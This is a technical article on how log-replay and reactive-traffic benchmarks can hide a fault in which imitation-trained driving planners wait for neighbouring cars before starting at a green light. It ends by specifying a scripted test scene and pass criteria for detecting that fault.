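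*PlanT 2.0* describes another deadlock from mutual waiting, this time in the CARLA simulator. The planner waited for a pedestrian to cross, but the simulator would not start the pedestrian walking until the car came closer. The researchers avoided the deadlock by removing stationary pedestrians from the planner's input. The simulator's fixed trigger rule partly caused the deadlock, but a tester who looked only at the stopped car would have blamed the planner alone.

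Some researchers would also dispute Bergamini and colleagues' name for the fault. Kumar and colleagues note that later work reinterpreted causal confusion as covariate shift driven by feedback. In this account, the planner's own actions lead it into situations that its training data hardly covered, and its errors there take it further from that data. This description fits well when the ego vehicle hesitates and keeps the car behind it stopped, but less well when the stopped car is alongside, because the ego vehicle did nothing to stop that car. The dispute is only about why the ego vehicle stays stopped at the green light.

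### Replications since 2021

No one appears to have repeated the comparison on a current planner. No published study counts how often a planner from 2025 or 2026 fails to start at a green light when the vehicles around it stay still, or compares such failures under log replay with those among reactive vehicles. The closest work consists of follow-ups by the Level 5 researchers and later studies that changed a planner's inputs or its traffic for other reasons.

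In *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) built another version of ChauffeurNet, with perturbations but without the extra losses. They tested it on 3,600 recorded 25-second sequences in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. It had 16 front, 56 side and 411 rear collisions per 1,000 miles. A version that also received the ego vehicle's past motion, hidden at random during training, had 678 rear collisions per 1,000 miles. A planner trained by driving in simulation, so that it learned from the consequences of its own actions, had 101.

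These figures suggest that late or slow driving was a persistent weakness of this kind of planner and that closed-loop training reduces it, but they don't show why the planners were slow. Scheel and colleagues discuss the differences in terms of covariate shift and do not test whether the planners used their neighbours as a cue. They also tested their own planner in a real car on a private track, where it stopped for a red light and crossed when the light turned green, but one successful start does not show which cue it used.

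Kothari and colleagues, who include Bergamini, list separate tests for particular kinds of scene as future work, giving the example of restarting at a junction with a traffic light. A year later, Kumar and colleagues were still testing on replayed logs.

Outside the group, *PlanT 2.0* came closest to the right method. Its altered scenes could have included traffic lights, which are among the planner's inputs, but none of its eight numbered findings concerns neighbouring vehicles at a green light. Testing this would take little compute, since training the planner took about six hours on two graphics cards. But even if the planner passed, the result would be hard to apply to planners trained on human driving. This planner imitates a rule-based driver that is never distracted, so the light probably predicts its starts better than it predicts a human's.

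Guo and colleagues audit trained planners by deleting one road user at a time from the planner's internal representation and measuring how far the plan moves. On SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, road users that could physically affect the drive had on average 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. But in individual frames, an irrelevant road user sometimes shifted the plan as much as a relevant one.

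That is evidence that a recent planner still responds to things it should ignore, but the audit could easily miss the green-light fault. Deleting a stationary car removes no movement, so a planner that waits for movement may plan to stay stopped with or without the car. The audit would then show no reliance on the car. By design, the audit also never flags a vehicle that its geometric rules class as relevant, such as a lead vehicle, so it would not reveal a planner that follows one through a red light.

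Peng and colleagues did change the traffic around current planners, replacing IDM neighbours with learned ones. With this change, the score of Diffusion-Planner, which learns by imitation, rose from 83.21 to 88.46 on randomly chosen scenarios and from 68.83 to 75.70 on harder ones. At least part of the gain must come from the neighbours, because the score for recorded human driving rose even more on the random scenarios, from 75.86 to 94.25. The result looks better for the planner than the SimNet result, but both settings are reactive, and an overall score can improve while the planner fails to start at green more often.

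The lack of a replication is therefore no reason to think that newer planners are free of the fault. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, calls this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It argues that each known instance has needed either its own fix or a laborious general remedy, in which an expert corrects the policy while it acts, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another. The best-known instances are the inertia problem and the tendency to repeat the previous action. A planner fixed for either of these could still wait for its neighbours to move.

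Much of the software for a rerun is public. Woven Planet's *l5kit.simulation.dataset module* documents a setting that makes neighbouring vehicles follow either their recorded positions or a model's output. By default, the model controls only vehicles within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. Anyone repeating the 2021 comparison with a newer planner would benefit from recording the ego vehicle's place in the queue and which neighbours had stopped at each standstill, because the original total cannot be broken down that way.

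## Why log replay passes a planner that watches its neighbours

In log replay, a planner that waits for its neighbours gets its cue whenever the recorded drivers left on time. Two start times are enough to show why. Let tₙ be the moment the neighbour starts and tₑ the moment the ego vehicle starts. A planner that has learned to follow its neighbour starts a short delay d after it:

tₑ = tₙ + d

In replay, the recording fixes tₙ and the ego vehicle cannot change it, so tₑ is also fixed and the ego vehicle leaves.

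In reactive simulation, suppose the neighbour is the following vehicle. It cannot leave until the ego vehicle has left, so it starts a reaction time r later, and tₙ = tₑ + r. Putting this into the first equation gives

tₑ = tₑ + r + d

Since r and d are both positive, no finite time satisfies this, and the ego vehicle never starts. If the neighbour is a car alongside whose driver is looking at a phone, tₙ and tₑ are both after the green phase ends.

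### A tenth of a second late

Suppose the human driver in the recording starts at 3.0 seconds, just after the car alongside. The planner reacts to that car and starts at 3.1 seconds. If the human and the planner both accelerate at 2 m/s², then at 8 seconds the human has covered ½ · 2 · 5² = 25 metres and the planner ½ · 2 · 4.9² ≈ 24 metres. If the neighbouring cars had waited instead, the planner would not have moved.

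The one-metre gap in replay then grows only to 1.4 metres, because the planner stays 0.1 seconds behind once both cars cruise at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The nuPlan benchmark gives progress along the route 5 of the 16 points in its weighted average. If progress means the planner's distance divided by the human's, the planner scores 0.96 on that item and loses about 0.01 from its total score, and a cautious planner that reads the light perfectly could easily lose more.

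Replay can expose the fault if the recording contains neighbours that stay put while the human drives off. Such recordings are as rare in a test set as in the training data. *TreeIRL* (2025) reports the mix of nuPlan scenarios used to test its planner. The car starts from rest in 12% of them and remains at rest in 18%, so staying still is correct more often than setting off. A thousand scenarios with that mix contain 120 starts. If one start in 200 happened at a green light beside neighbours that stayed put (an invented but generous figure), the test set would contain 0.6 such cases on average. nuPlan averages its score over all scenarios, so a complete deadlock in one of the thousand would lower the overall score by at most 0.001.

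### When the ego vehicle does stall

Some planners hesitate even in replay, for instance because they watch the car behind, which in the recording left after the human did. The test result then depends on that car. Suppose it stands 2 metres back, and its recorded driver started one second after the human and accelerated at the same rate. If the ego vehicle doesn't move, the replayed car covers the 2 metres in √2 ≈ 1.4 seconds and hits it 2.4 seconds after the human's start, so no standstill in this scene can last longer than that.

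If the ego vehicle starts less than one second after the human did, it still moves off before the replayed car behind it. If it starts later, that car gains on it, and at a cruising speed of 14 m/s, a further 0.14 seconds of delay uses up the 2-metre gap between them. A planner that starts up to 1.1 seconds late therefore appears to depart normally, and one that starts later than that is hit from behind.

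Testers have good reasons to discount rear collisions in replay. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a planner by reinforcement learning, notes that staying stationary can cause a collision when the traffic does not react. *TreeIRL* calls rear collisions improbable artefacts of the ego vehicle driving slightly slower than in the recording, and treats them as a sign of poor progress rather than poor safety. It counts only collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down, which excludes any collision that happens because the ego vehicle failed to go.

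Li and colleagues measured how many of the collisions in log replay disappear when the traffic can brake. They used their testbed, AETHER, to run four planners through 55 reconstructed street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with three starting states per scene and up to 12 seconds per run. They did each run once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake for the ego vehicle, and obtained 656 usable pairs. They counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

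| Planner | At fault: replay | At fault: reactive | Not at fault: replay | Not at fault: reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 episodes to 9. Of 200 such collisions under replay, 98% were rear-end. The ego vehicle had braked hard shortly beforehand in only 6% of them, so sudden stops do not explain most of them. Most often, the ego vehicle was driving more slowly than the human had.

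According to the paper's abstract, replay inflates collision rates while "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself". The table strongly supports the first claim but only weakly supports the second. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, or by 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. The count rose for all four planners, which is suggestive, but they drove the same scenes, so these are not four independent results. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim than the abstract, reporting no significant change.

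The ego vehicle was stationary in about 20 of the 200 collisions (10%), and these are the cases relevant to the green-light fault. AETHER doesn't model traffic lights, so nobody can tell whether the ego vehicle should have been moving in any of them. Even if it had been standing at a green light, the fault rule would always have counted the planner as not at fault. In the reactive run, the car behind would have stopped, so there would have been no collision to investigate.

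A tester who has only replay can still get a short list of possible stalls from these discarded collisions by selecting those in which the ego vehicle was stationary, the light was green and the recorded human had already left. In AETHER, the first condition alone reduces 200 collisions to about 20. The list would miss every planner whose cue arrived on time, so an empty list is no evidence that a planner is sound.

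### Open-loop error and the ego vehicle's own speed

Open-loop evaluation can hide the fault even more completely, because the inputs usually include the ego vehicle's recorded speed. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that has no cameras and receives only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, its planned positions over the next three seconds were off by 0.35 metres on average. UniAD and VAD, which use six cameras, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's own state.

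The team then altered VAD's inputs one at a time. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, the planner detected no objects, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images but set the input speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres, because the planner produced almost stationary paths while the recorded car drove on. The researchers attribute much of this to the data. In 73.9% of nuScenes, the car drives roughly straight ahead, so continuing at the current speed is usually a good plan.

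At a junction, the same shortcut gives the right action in nearly every frame. While the human driver waits, the recorded speed is zero and staying stopped is usually right. Once the driver has pulled away, the recorded speed is positive and continuing is right, even if the planner would never have started by itself. Only the frames between the change to green and the first movement test the decision to start.

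Those frames add little to the average error, even for a deliberately bad planner. Suppose it plans to stand still in every frame until the recorded car is rolling. The human starts one second after green and accelerates at 2 m/s², and the recording has ten frames per second. In the ten frames before the start, the planner's error three seconds ahead grows from 4 metres to about 8.4, with an average of 6.1. Averaged over a 20-second recording, this adds 0.3 metres to the three-second error. If one recording in eight contains such a start, it adds about 0.04 metres over the whole test set. For comparison, VAD's three-second error is 0.60 metres. A planner that watches its neighbours would add even less error, because a neighbour may already be moving in several of those ten frames.

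Open-loop scores can even favour the planner that drives worse. In the nuPlan baselines of Karnchanachari and colleagues, UrbanDriver, an imitation-trained planner, scored 0.90 in open loop, while a planner that simply follows the IDM formula scored 0.30. When the planners drove among replayed vehicles, the IDM planner scored 0.73 and UrbanDriver scored 0.68.

### What the main benchmarks replay and score

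A fault that the traffic model doesn't expose could still show up in the score if the score penalised a failure to start. Current benchmarks differ widely on this. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes nuPlan's scenarios as 15-second simulations, scored the same way in replay and reactive modes. NAVSIM reuses nuPlan's recordings to test planners that work from camera images, and Bench2Drive runs planners in the CARLA simulator.

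| Benchmark | What the neighbours do | Length of a test | What the total score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, replay mode | Repeat their recorded movements | 15 s | At-fault collisions, drivable area, direction, progress, time to collision, speed limit, comfort |
| nuPlan, reactive mode | Vehicles follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements | 15 s | The same |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Repeat their recorded movements | 4 s, from a single plan | At-fault collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision, comfort |
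| NAVSIM, version 2 | Follow IDM | 4 s, then 4 s more from artificial viewpoints | The same, plus lane keeping, direction, traffic lights and further comfort checks |
| Bench2Drive | React in CARLA | Whole routes, often more than a minute | A driving score, and the share of routes completed without infractions |

nuPlan's total leaves out traffic-light violations altogether. This matters more for the false start than for the deadlock. A planner that follows the turning lane's traffic through a red light into an empty junction loses nothing, and it gains progress over a planner that waits. Replay may send a recorded car across its path, but if the junction happens to be clear, the score treats the error as brisk driving.

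Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they tried a traffic-light term for version 1 but dropped it because the recorded human drivers frequently appeared to run red lights. The light colours came from nuPlan's inferred labels, so a penalty based on them would punish planners for labelling errors.

Even with perfect labels, the traffic-light term that benchmarks usually use would not catch a deadlock. *TreeIRL* reports violations as a separate measure and counts one when the ego vehicle crosses the stop line on red, so a car that never leaves the line has no violations.

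The deadlock can therefore lower the score only through progress, and the benchmarks differ in how much progress is worth. In nuPlan, a car that makes almost none scores zero for the scenario. Version 1 of NAVSIM has no such rule. Its score is

NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for the ego vehicle's progress and C for comfort. A car that stands still at a green light stays on the road and rides very comfortably. If a replayed car hits it from behind, the collision is not its fault, and the time-to-collision check ignores vehicles behind it. It loses only the progress term and scores 7/12, or 58 points out of 100.

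AETHER scores its planners with the same formula. On a subset of 20 scenes, UniAD averaged 44 points in reactive traffic, while a planner that never moved could have scored up to 58.

NAVSIM also discards the progress term when even a good plan would cover less than 5 metres. A car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² needs 2.2 seconds to go that far. If the best plan could not start moving until more than 1.8 seconds into the four-second test, a planner would lose no points for standing still.

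The benchmark's filter removes most of these empty cases by dropping frames in which holding the present speed scores more than 80 points. A stopped car holds its speed by standing still, so most of the remaining frames with a stopped car are ones in which it should start moving. They therefore test starting better than the average nuPlan scenario does. But the planner receives only a recorded moment and the 1.5 seconds before it, often with the neighbours already moving, and plans once, so it is never tested in a deadlock where it and its neighbours wait for each other to move.

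### A planner that cannot see the light

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tests how much of a benchmark score depends on seeing the current traffic. It replaces the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored encodings of earlier drives through the same place. The altered planner, MemoryDrivoR, has information about the road layout and its own speed, acceleration and driving command, but not about the colour of the light or the positions of other vehicles.

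On version 1 of NAVSIM, MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with its cameras and 94.8 for the human driver. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) has already passed the human with 95.3, so the benchmark has little room left for higher scores. DrivoR fell to 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories, so knowledge of the place accounts for much of MemoryDrivoR's score.

Version 2 of NAVSIM does score traffic-light compliance, and the blind planner, MemoryDrivoR, did as well on it as the sighted one, DrivoR. MemoryDrivoR scored 100.0 in the first stage and 98.7 in the second, while DrivoR scored 99.8 and 98.3. A baseline that only holds its speed scored 99.3 and 98.1. A planner can evidently score close to 100 without reading the signal, so a high score is not evidence that it responds to the light rather than to its neighbours.

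Löwens and colleagues attribute part of the result to the short tests. In most tests where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light, the recorded car had already begun to brake when the test started. The planner could infer this from its initial speed and acceleration, and only had to keep braking for four seconds. It gets a similar clue at a green light if the recorded car is already rolling when the test starts.

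Closed-loop tests remove this help, because after the first step the planner's own actions determine its speed. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in another simulator, RealEngine, MemoryDrivoR scored about the same as DrivoR in open loop (87.1 against 86.6) but much lower in closed loop (72.3 against 88.2), even though the tests were equally short and the other vehicles still did not react. Closed-loop replay therefore improves on open-loop testing for a planner that relies on its own recorded motion, but not for one that relies on its neighbours, because their motion still comes from the recording.

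Bench2Drive separated the two planners most clearly, with driving scores of 34.7 and 61.0. Every scenario there starts with the car at rest, so a planner can't infer anything from the initial speed. The routes that MemoryDrivoR completed lasted 79 seconds on average, which is long enough to observe a car staying stopped through a green light. The result would still need investigation, because even DrivoR with its cameras completed only 30.5% of the routes without an infraction, and the total does not separate failures to start from other failures.

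Peng and colleagues face the same problem in nuPlan-R. They add a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero, because a single average can hide serious failures. But a scenario can fail for extremely low progress, a severe collision, leaving the road or driving the wrong way, so the success rate doesn't show which failures are deadlocks. To find a deadlock in any of these benchmarks, a tester has to open the individual runs and look for a stationary car at a green light.

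### The case for replay

Replay can still be a useful general test because it needs no traffic model, whereas reactive results can depend heavily on the model used. When Li and colleagues replaced AETHER's reactive traffic with three IDM vehicles, the collision outcome changed in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with only 5 to 6% when they repeated the original set-up. UniAD's score rose from 44 to 59 points. The swap changed the density of traffic as well as its behaviour, so these differences overstate the effect of behaviour alone. The team has not tested whether its reactive traffic matches real driving.

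Saving compute is a weaker reason to use replay than it used to be, at least when the simulator has to produce camera images. One step of AETHER with UniAD takes 1.97 seconds on a single graphics card. Moving all the road users, including the reactive ones, and checking for collisions takes 0.08 seconds of that. Nearly all the rest is spent rendering and restoring the images and running the planner, which closed-loop replay also requires. NAVSIM needs much less compute because it uses only one plan and renders no new images, but it is not closed-loop.

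Planner rankings also tend to survive the change from replay to reactive traffic. AETHER's four planners finished in the same order in both, although the differences between neighbouring places were too small to be reliable. The four baselines of Karnchanachari and colleagues kept their order as well:

| Planner | nuPlan score, replay | nuPlan score, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 0.73 | 0.76 |
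| UrbanDriver | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Raster planner | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Simple planner | 0.32 | 0.37 |

In reactive traffic, scores rose slightly for the two planners with hand-written rules and fell slightly for the two that learned by imitation. A reluctance to start would cause such a fall, but the losses are only 0.01, and the researchers warn that IDM traffic may favour a planner that uses IDM itself. *CaRL* reports a larger gap of the same kind: in reactive traffic, the imitation-trained Diffusion Planner scores ten points out of 100 below the rule-based PDM-Closed. The traffic model may be responsible here too, since Peng and colleagues found that Diffusion Planner scored higher when learned neighbours replaced the IDM ones.

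A stable ranking does not show that any of the planners is free of the fault. Planners trained on similar recordings may all have it, and if it lowers all their scores equally, their order stays the same. The rise in passiveness with SimNet appeared when a single planner was run in two kinds of traffic, a test that did not rank planners.

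## Building a simulation in which the deadlock can appear

Reactive neighbours make a deadlock possible, but a faulty planner may not deadlock even with them. That depends on what the neighbours do when the light turns green, and in most traffic models at least one of them drives off promptly.

### One attentive driver hides the fault

Suppose two cars are side by side at a red light, and both have the simplest form of the fault, in which a car starts only after a neighbour has moved 0.2 metres. Each waits for the other, so neither ever moves, even after the light turns green. The same could happen to the planner and its neighbours in SimNet.

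Now add a car C on the other side of A, with a driver who obeys the light. C starts one second after green and accelerates at 2 m/s², moving 0.2 metres in the next 0.45 seconds. A then starts at 1.45 seconds, and B starts in response to A's movement at 1.9 seconds. All three cars are moving within two seconds of green, and A and B look like slightly slow human drivers.

A deadlock can therefore occur only if every neighbour the planner responds to stays still at the same time. If there are three neighbours and each starts on its own in nine runs out of ten, all three stay still in only one run in a thousand. A tester who runs 200 scenes will most likely see no deadlock.

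Realistic traffic is poorly suited to finding the fault, because real drivers nearly always start on green. To find out whether a planner has the fault, the tester needs to simulate neighbouring cars that stay stopped after the light turns green. Realistic traffic is the right choice for estimating how often a faulty planner would get stuck on the road.

### What IDM vehicles do on green

The Intelligent Driver Model sets a vehicle's acceleration to

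a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants are the gap s₀ that the driver keeps at a standstill, the following time T, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b.

For a car alongside the ego vehicle with an empty lane ahead, v is zero and s is very large, so the bracket equals 1 and the car accelerates at the full rate a from the first instant of green. With a = 1 m/s², it moves 0.2 metres in 0.63 seconds, before a human with a one-second reaction time would touch the accelerator. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that IDM vehicles do not react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, so the car does not react to the ego vehicle either. An IDM car in the next lane is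 therefore an even more dependable cue than a real one.

For a car stopped behind a stationary ego vehicle, the formula reduces to a · [1 − (s₀/s)²]. If the car stands exactly s₀ behind, its acceleration is zero and it waits for as long as the ego vehicle does. But simulators usually place vehicles where the recording had them. If the car stopped 3 metres behind and s₀ is 2 metres, it rolls forward by a metre, which takes about four seconds with T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². With a planner like the one Bergamini and colleagues tested, this movement could end a deadlock on green or cause a false start on red. Setting s₀ to the recorded gap prevents this movement.

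The formula has no term for a traffic light, so the simulator needs a separate rule, such as treating the stop line as a stationary vehicle while the light is red. In the CARLA simulator, the source file *TrafficLightStage.cpp* contains a traffic-light check for each background vehicle. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues describe how IDM vehicles follow the lane and respond to the ego vehicle and to one another, but do not mention lights. A tester can check whether these vehicles obey lights by sending a single one up to a red light and noting when it stops and when it leaves. If it ignores the light, it may give the ego vehicle its cue to start while the light is still red.

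nuPlan's recorded lights are also a poor basis for this test, and not only because many of the inferred colours are wrong. The labels count amber as green, so a test that relies on them may fail a planner for refusing to start on amber. It is safer to script the light.

### Vehicles learned from recordings

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with SMART, a network trained on recordings to predict each vehicle's next short movement. Over eight seconds, SMART vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from where the recorded vehicles had been, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM vehicles. In turning lanes, SMART vehicles entered the junction much sooner than IDM vehicles while obeying the lights. Other researchers have adopted the set-up in *Driving is a Game* (2025), which tests its planner in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic.

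Peng and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in nuPlan-R, using a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. In both studies, purely rule-based planners gained nothing from the change, but the results differ for planners that learn by imitation. Hagedorn and colleagues ran 14 planners, and the imitation-trained ones lost an average of 5.2 points out of 100 on the standard scenarios. In nuPlan-R, four out of five learned planners gained points. The scores below are for the recorded human drive and for one planner that appears in both studies.

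| Driver of the ego vehicle | Study | Replayed neighbours | IDM neighbours | Learned neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | Hagedorn and colleagues | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Recorded human | Peng and colleagues | Not reported | 75.86 | 94.25 |
| Diffusion Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| Diffusion Planner | Peng and colleagues | Not reported | 83.21 | 88.46 |

The studies used different sets of scenarios, so small differences between their results mean little, but that doesn't easily explain why the changes went in opposite directions. One likely reason is that much of the traffic in nuPlan-R is still replayed, since only the k vehicles with the highest "interaction score" react to the ego vehicle. That would also explain why the recorded human driver scores about as well there as in pure replay.

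The interaction score shows which neighbours are likely to react at a green light. For vehicle i it is

w_d · exp(−dᵢ/d₀) + w_v · |vᵢ|/max|v| + w_h · (1 − |cos Δθᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle, vᵢ its relative speed and Δθᵢ the difference in heading. The constant d₀ sets the range, and the three w's are weights. A car stopped alongside or behind has the same speed and heading as the stationary ego vehicle, so only the distance term counts, and that is always less than w_d. A car waiting on the cross street stands at right angles and gets the whole of w_h. With equal weights, every car on the cross street would outrank the two neighbours that matter. Unless k is large, the car alongside would then leave at its recorded time and hide the fault.

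Neither study's scores provide much evidence about how planners start from rest. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART traffic lowered scores less, or even raised them, in scenarios where the ego vehicle begins to cross a signal-controlled junction. But the benchmark's documentation (nuPlan, 2023) defines that scenario type as one in which the ego vehicle is "not stopped". The "stationary in traffic" type does begin with a stopped car, but its definition requires more than six vehicles within 8 metres and doesn't mention a traffic light. None of the 14 scenario types is defined as a car first in line when the light turns green.

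#### Learned neighbours that get stuck themselves

Bergamini and colleagues reported that SimNet's vehicles shared the planner's fault, and newer designs make this likely. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture, scene representation and set of possible movements for the traffic model and the planner. If both are also trained on the same recordings, both can learn to wait for neighbouring vehicles to move. A deadlock then appears easily, but the tester cannot tell from the standstill alone how the planner would behave among human drivers.

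SMART vehicles could get stuck for another reason. Every half second, the simulation encodes the last second of the scene and gives each vehicle its most probable next movement, which makes the runs repeatable. Once the light has been green and all the vehicles have been still for a full second, the encoded scene stops changing, so each vehicle's most probable movement stops changing too. If that movement is "stay", the vehicle remains still until something else moves.

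Suppose the network gives "start" a probability of 0.3 at each half-second step. A vehicle that sampled its movements from these probabilities would leave after 1.7 seconds on average, but one that always made the most probable movement would never leave. This follows from the set-up, but Hagedorn and colleagues do not report such a case. Their software also supports random sampling, so a tester who finds a SMART vehicle stuck can rerun the scene with sampling turned on to see whether the vehicle leaves.

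#### Learned neighbours that drive into the ego vehicle

Some learned traffic models fail in the opposite way, by moving vehicles forward when the ego vehicle is in their path. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) studied three world models, networks that learn to predict how a whole scene develops. It simulated 4,393 recorded scenes twice, first with the model driving every vehicle and then with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded drive while the model drove the rest. It called the simulation confused if the realism score (1 is best) fell by more than 0.05 in the second run, either for the whole scene or for the other vehicles alone.

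| World model | Realism score when it drives every vehicle | Scenes in which the simulation was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

In one scene, TrafficBots predicted that the ego vehicle would cross the junction without slowing down, but the human driver had stopped as the light turned yellow. When the ego vehicle repeated that stop, the car behind did not react and drove into it. A follower like this would end a green-light deadlock with a rear collision, just as a replayed car does.

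A tester could not have predicted the confusion from the standard realism score, since GUMP scores higher than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference between these two models and SMART to training. TrafficBots and GUMP learn by driving all the vehicles together and come to rely on the other vehicles cooperating, while SMART learns from recorded positions. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with a random tenth of the vehicles following their recorded paths, its confusion rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%.

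SMART's low rate is encouraging, but the ego vehicle in these runs always did what the human had done and was never deliberately held at a green light. Before using any learned model for this test, it is worth holding the ego vehicle at a green light and watching the car behind it for the length of a run.

### Checking the traffic with a known driver

When a planner does badly in a new kind of traffic, the traffic may be the cause. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) ran a control for this in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's driving data in which the ego vehicle moved, and had it repeat the human's drive. It collided in 0.1% of the scenes when the neighbouring vehicles were also replayed, and in 17.6%, or roughly 680 scenes, when IDM controlled them.

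The human's driving was the same in both runs, so the extra collisions don't reflect its quality. They happen because the IDM vehicles leave their recorded positions and a replayed human cannot brake for them. In the same IDM traffic, an imitation-trained planner called MTR collided in 12.4% of the scenes when a controller smoothed its output. It collided less often than the replayed human, presumably because it can respond to what is in front of it. Without the control run, a reader might blame the planner for all of its collisions.

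A repeat of the human's drive is a useful check for the green-light test too, since it confirms that the path across the junction is physically clear. Two artificial drivers make better controls, however, because they show whether the test separates a sound planner from a faulty one:

- One starts a second after green and brakes for anything ahead. It should leave whether its neighbours move or not. If it doesn't, something is blocking the road or the light is not reaching the driver correctly.
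- The other starts only when a neighbour has moved 0.2 metres, like cars A and B above. It should get stuck when the neighbours stay still. If it leaves, some vehicle in the scene is still moving.

### Specifying the test

Scripted neighbours avoid most of the problems of IDM and learned traffic because the tester decides when each one moves. They are less realistic, but drivers commonly miss green lights while looking at their phones, and a car behind the ego vehicle has to wait.

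Automatic searches for hard scenarios may miss the deadlock. Nie and colleagues retrain some of the simulated vehicles to lower the planner's score, but they choose candidate attackers partly by the threat each one poses, and a stationary car in the next lane poses hardly any. A car that makes the planner wait could still in principle count as a successful attacker, because the score includes progress.

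A suitable scene has the following settings. The numbers are reasonable choices, not an established standard.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | At rest, first in line, one metre before the stop line, with a route straight ahead |
| Road ahead | Empty for at least 50 metres beyond the junction; no pedestrians; cross traffic absent or stopped at its own red light |
| Neighbours | One car alongside and one behind, both at rest |
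| Light | Red for 3 seconds, then green until the end |
| "Wait" run | Both neighbours stay still until the end |
| "Go" run | The car alongside leaves one second after green; the car behind follows when the ego vehicle has made room |
| Length | 15 seconds, 12 of them green |

The car behind has to be reactive in the "go" run, to avoid the rear collisions of log replay.

During the red period, the planner's input history fills with frames of the ego vehicle waiting at the light. nuPlan gives a planner up to two seconds of history, so after three seconds at rest the inputs no longer show the ego vehicle arriving. If the vehicles have to drive up to the line first, the script can trigger the green light when they have stopped instead of at a fixed time. An example by Foretellix, which makes simulation software for testing automated driving, turns the light green only after a car has stopped.

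The choice of signal states also matters. ASAM's *Traffic lights*, part of a widely used standard for describing test scenarios, defines two relevant states: "attention", for a signal that is about to change to "go", and "go_exclusive", in which crossing traffic has to stop. If the light switches directly from "stop" to "go_exclusive", the planner gets no advance warning and does not need to yield to cross traffic.

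#### How long to wait

For many planners, twelve seconds of green is long enough to distinguish a late start from no start. Nothing moves in the "wait" run, so a planner with two seconds of history receives the same inputs at every step once the light has been green for two seconds. If it has no other memory and no randomness, it returns the same plan each time.

That plan may even have the ego vehicle stand still for three seconds and then drive off. The planner replaces the plan ten times a second, and if each new plan again starts with a three-second wait, the car never leaves. A single plan from this run could look sensible, so the tester should measure how far the car has moved.

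Planners with a longer memory, random choices or noisy camera images can still start moving later, so they are better tested over a whole green phase of perhaps 30 seconds. Ordinary nuPlan scenarios last 15 seconds, and the light changes when it did in the recording. If it turns green at the twelfth second, the remaining three seconds are too short to tell a slow planner from a stuck one.

#### What counts as a pass

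Define the start as the moment the ego vehicle has moved one metre, so that a short creep forward doesn't count. A human who reacts in one second and accelerates at 2 m/s² gets there two seconds after green. A planner passes if, in every "wait" run, it starts

- after the light has turned green, and no more than 5 seconds after, and
- no more than 1 second later than in the matching "go" run.

The one-second limit catches a weaker form of the fault. A planner that starts after 2 seconds when the car alongside leaves, and after 4.5 seconds when it stays, meets the five-second limit, but the 2.5-second difference shows that its start time wrongly depends on the other car.

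Running each scene both ways also helps to narrow down the cause of a failure:

| "Wait" run | "Go" run | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | Starts | No deadlock in this scene |
| Never starts | Starts | A green-light deadlock |
| Never starts | Never starts | Another cause, such as a misread light or the inertia problem, though the planner may also be waiting for the car behind |
| Starts | Never starts | The planner may be yielding to the moving car alongside |

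The third row is an exception because the car behind cannot move first in either run. A variant in which the car behind rolls forward half a metre on green will show whether that movement is the cue.

#### How many runs

Repeating an identical scene with a deterministic planner adds no information, so the repeats need to differ in ways that should not affect the decision, such as the junction, the neighbours' sizes and exact positions, and the length of the red period (as long as it exceeds the planner's history).

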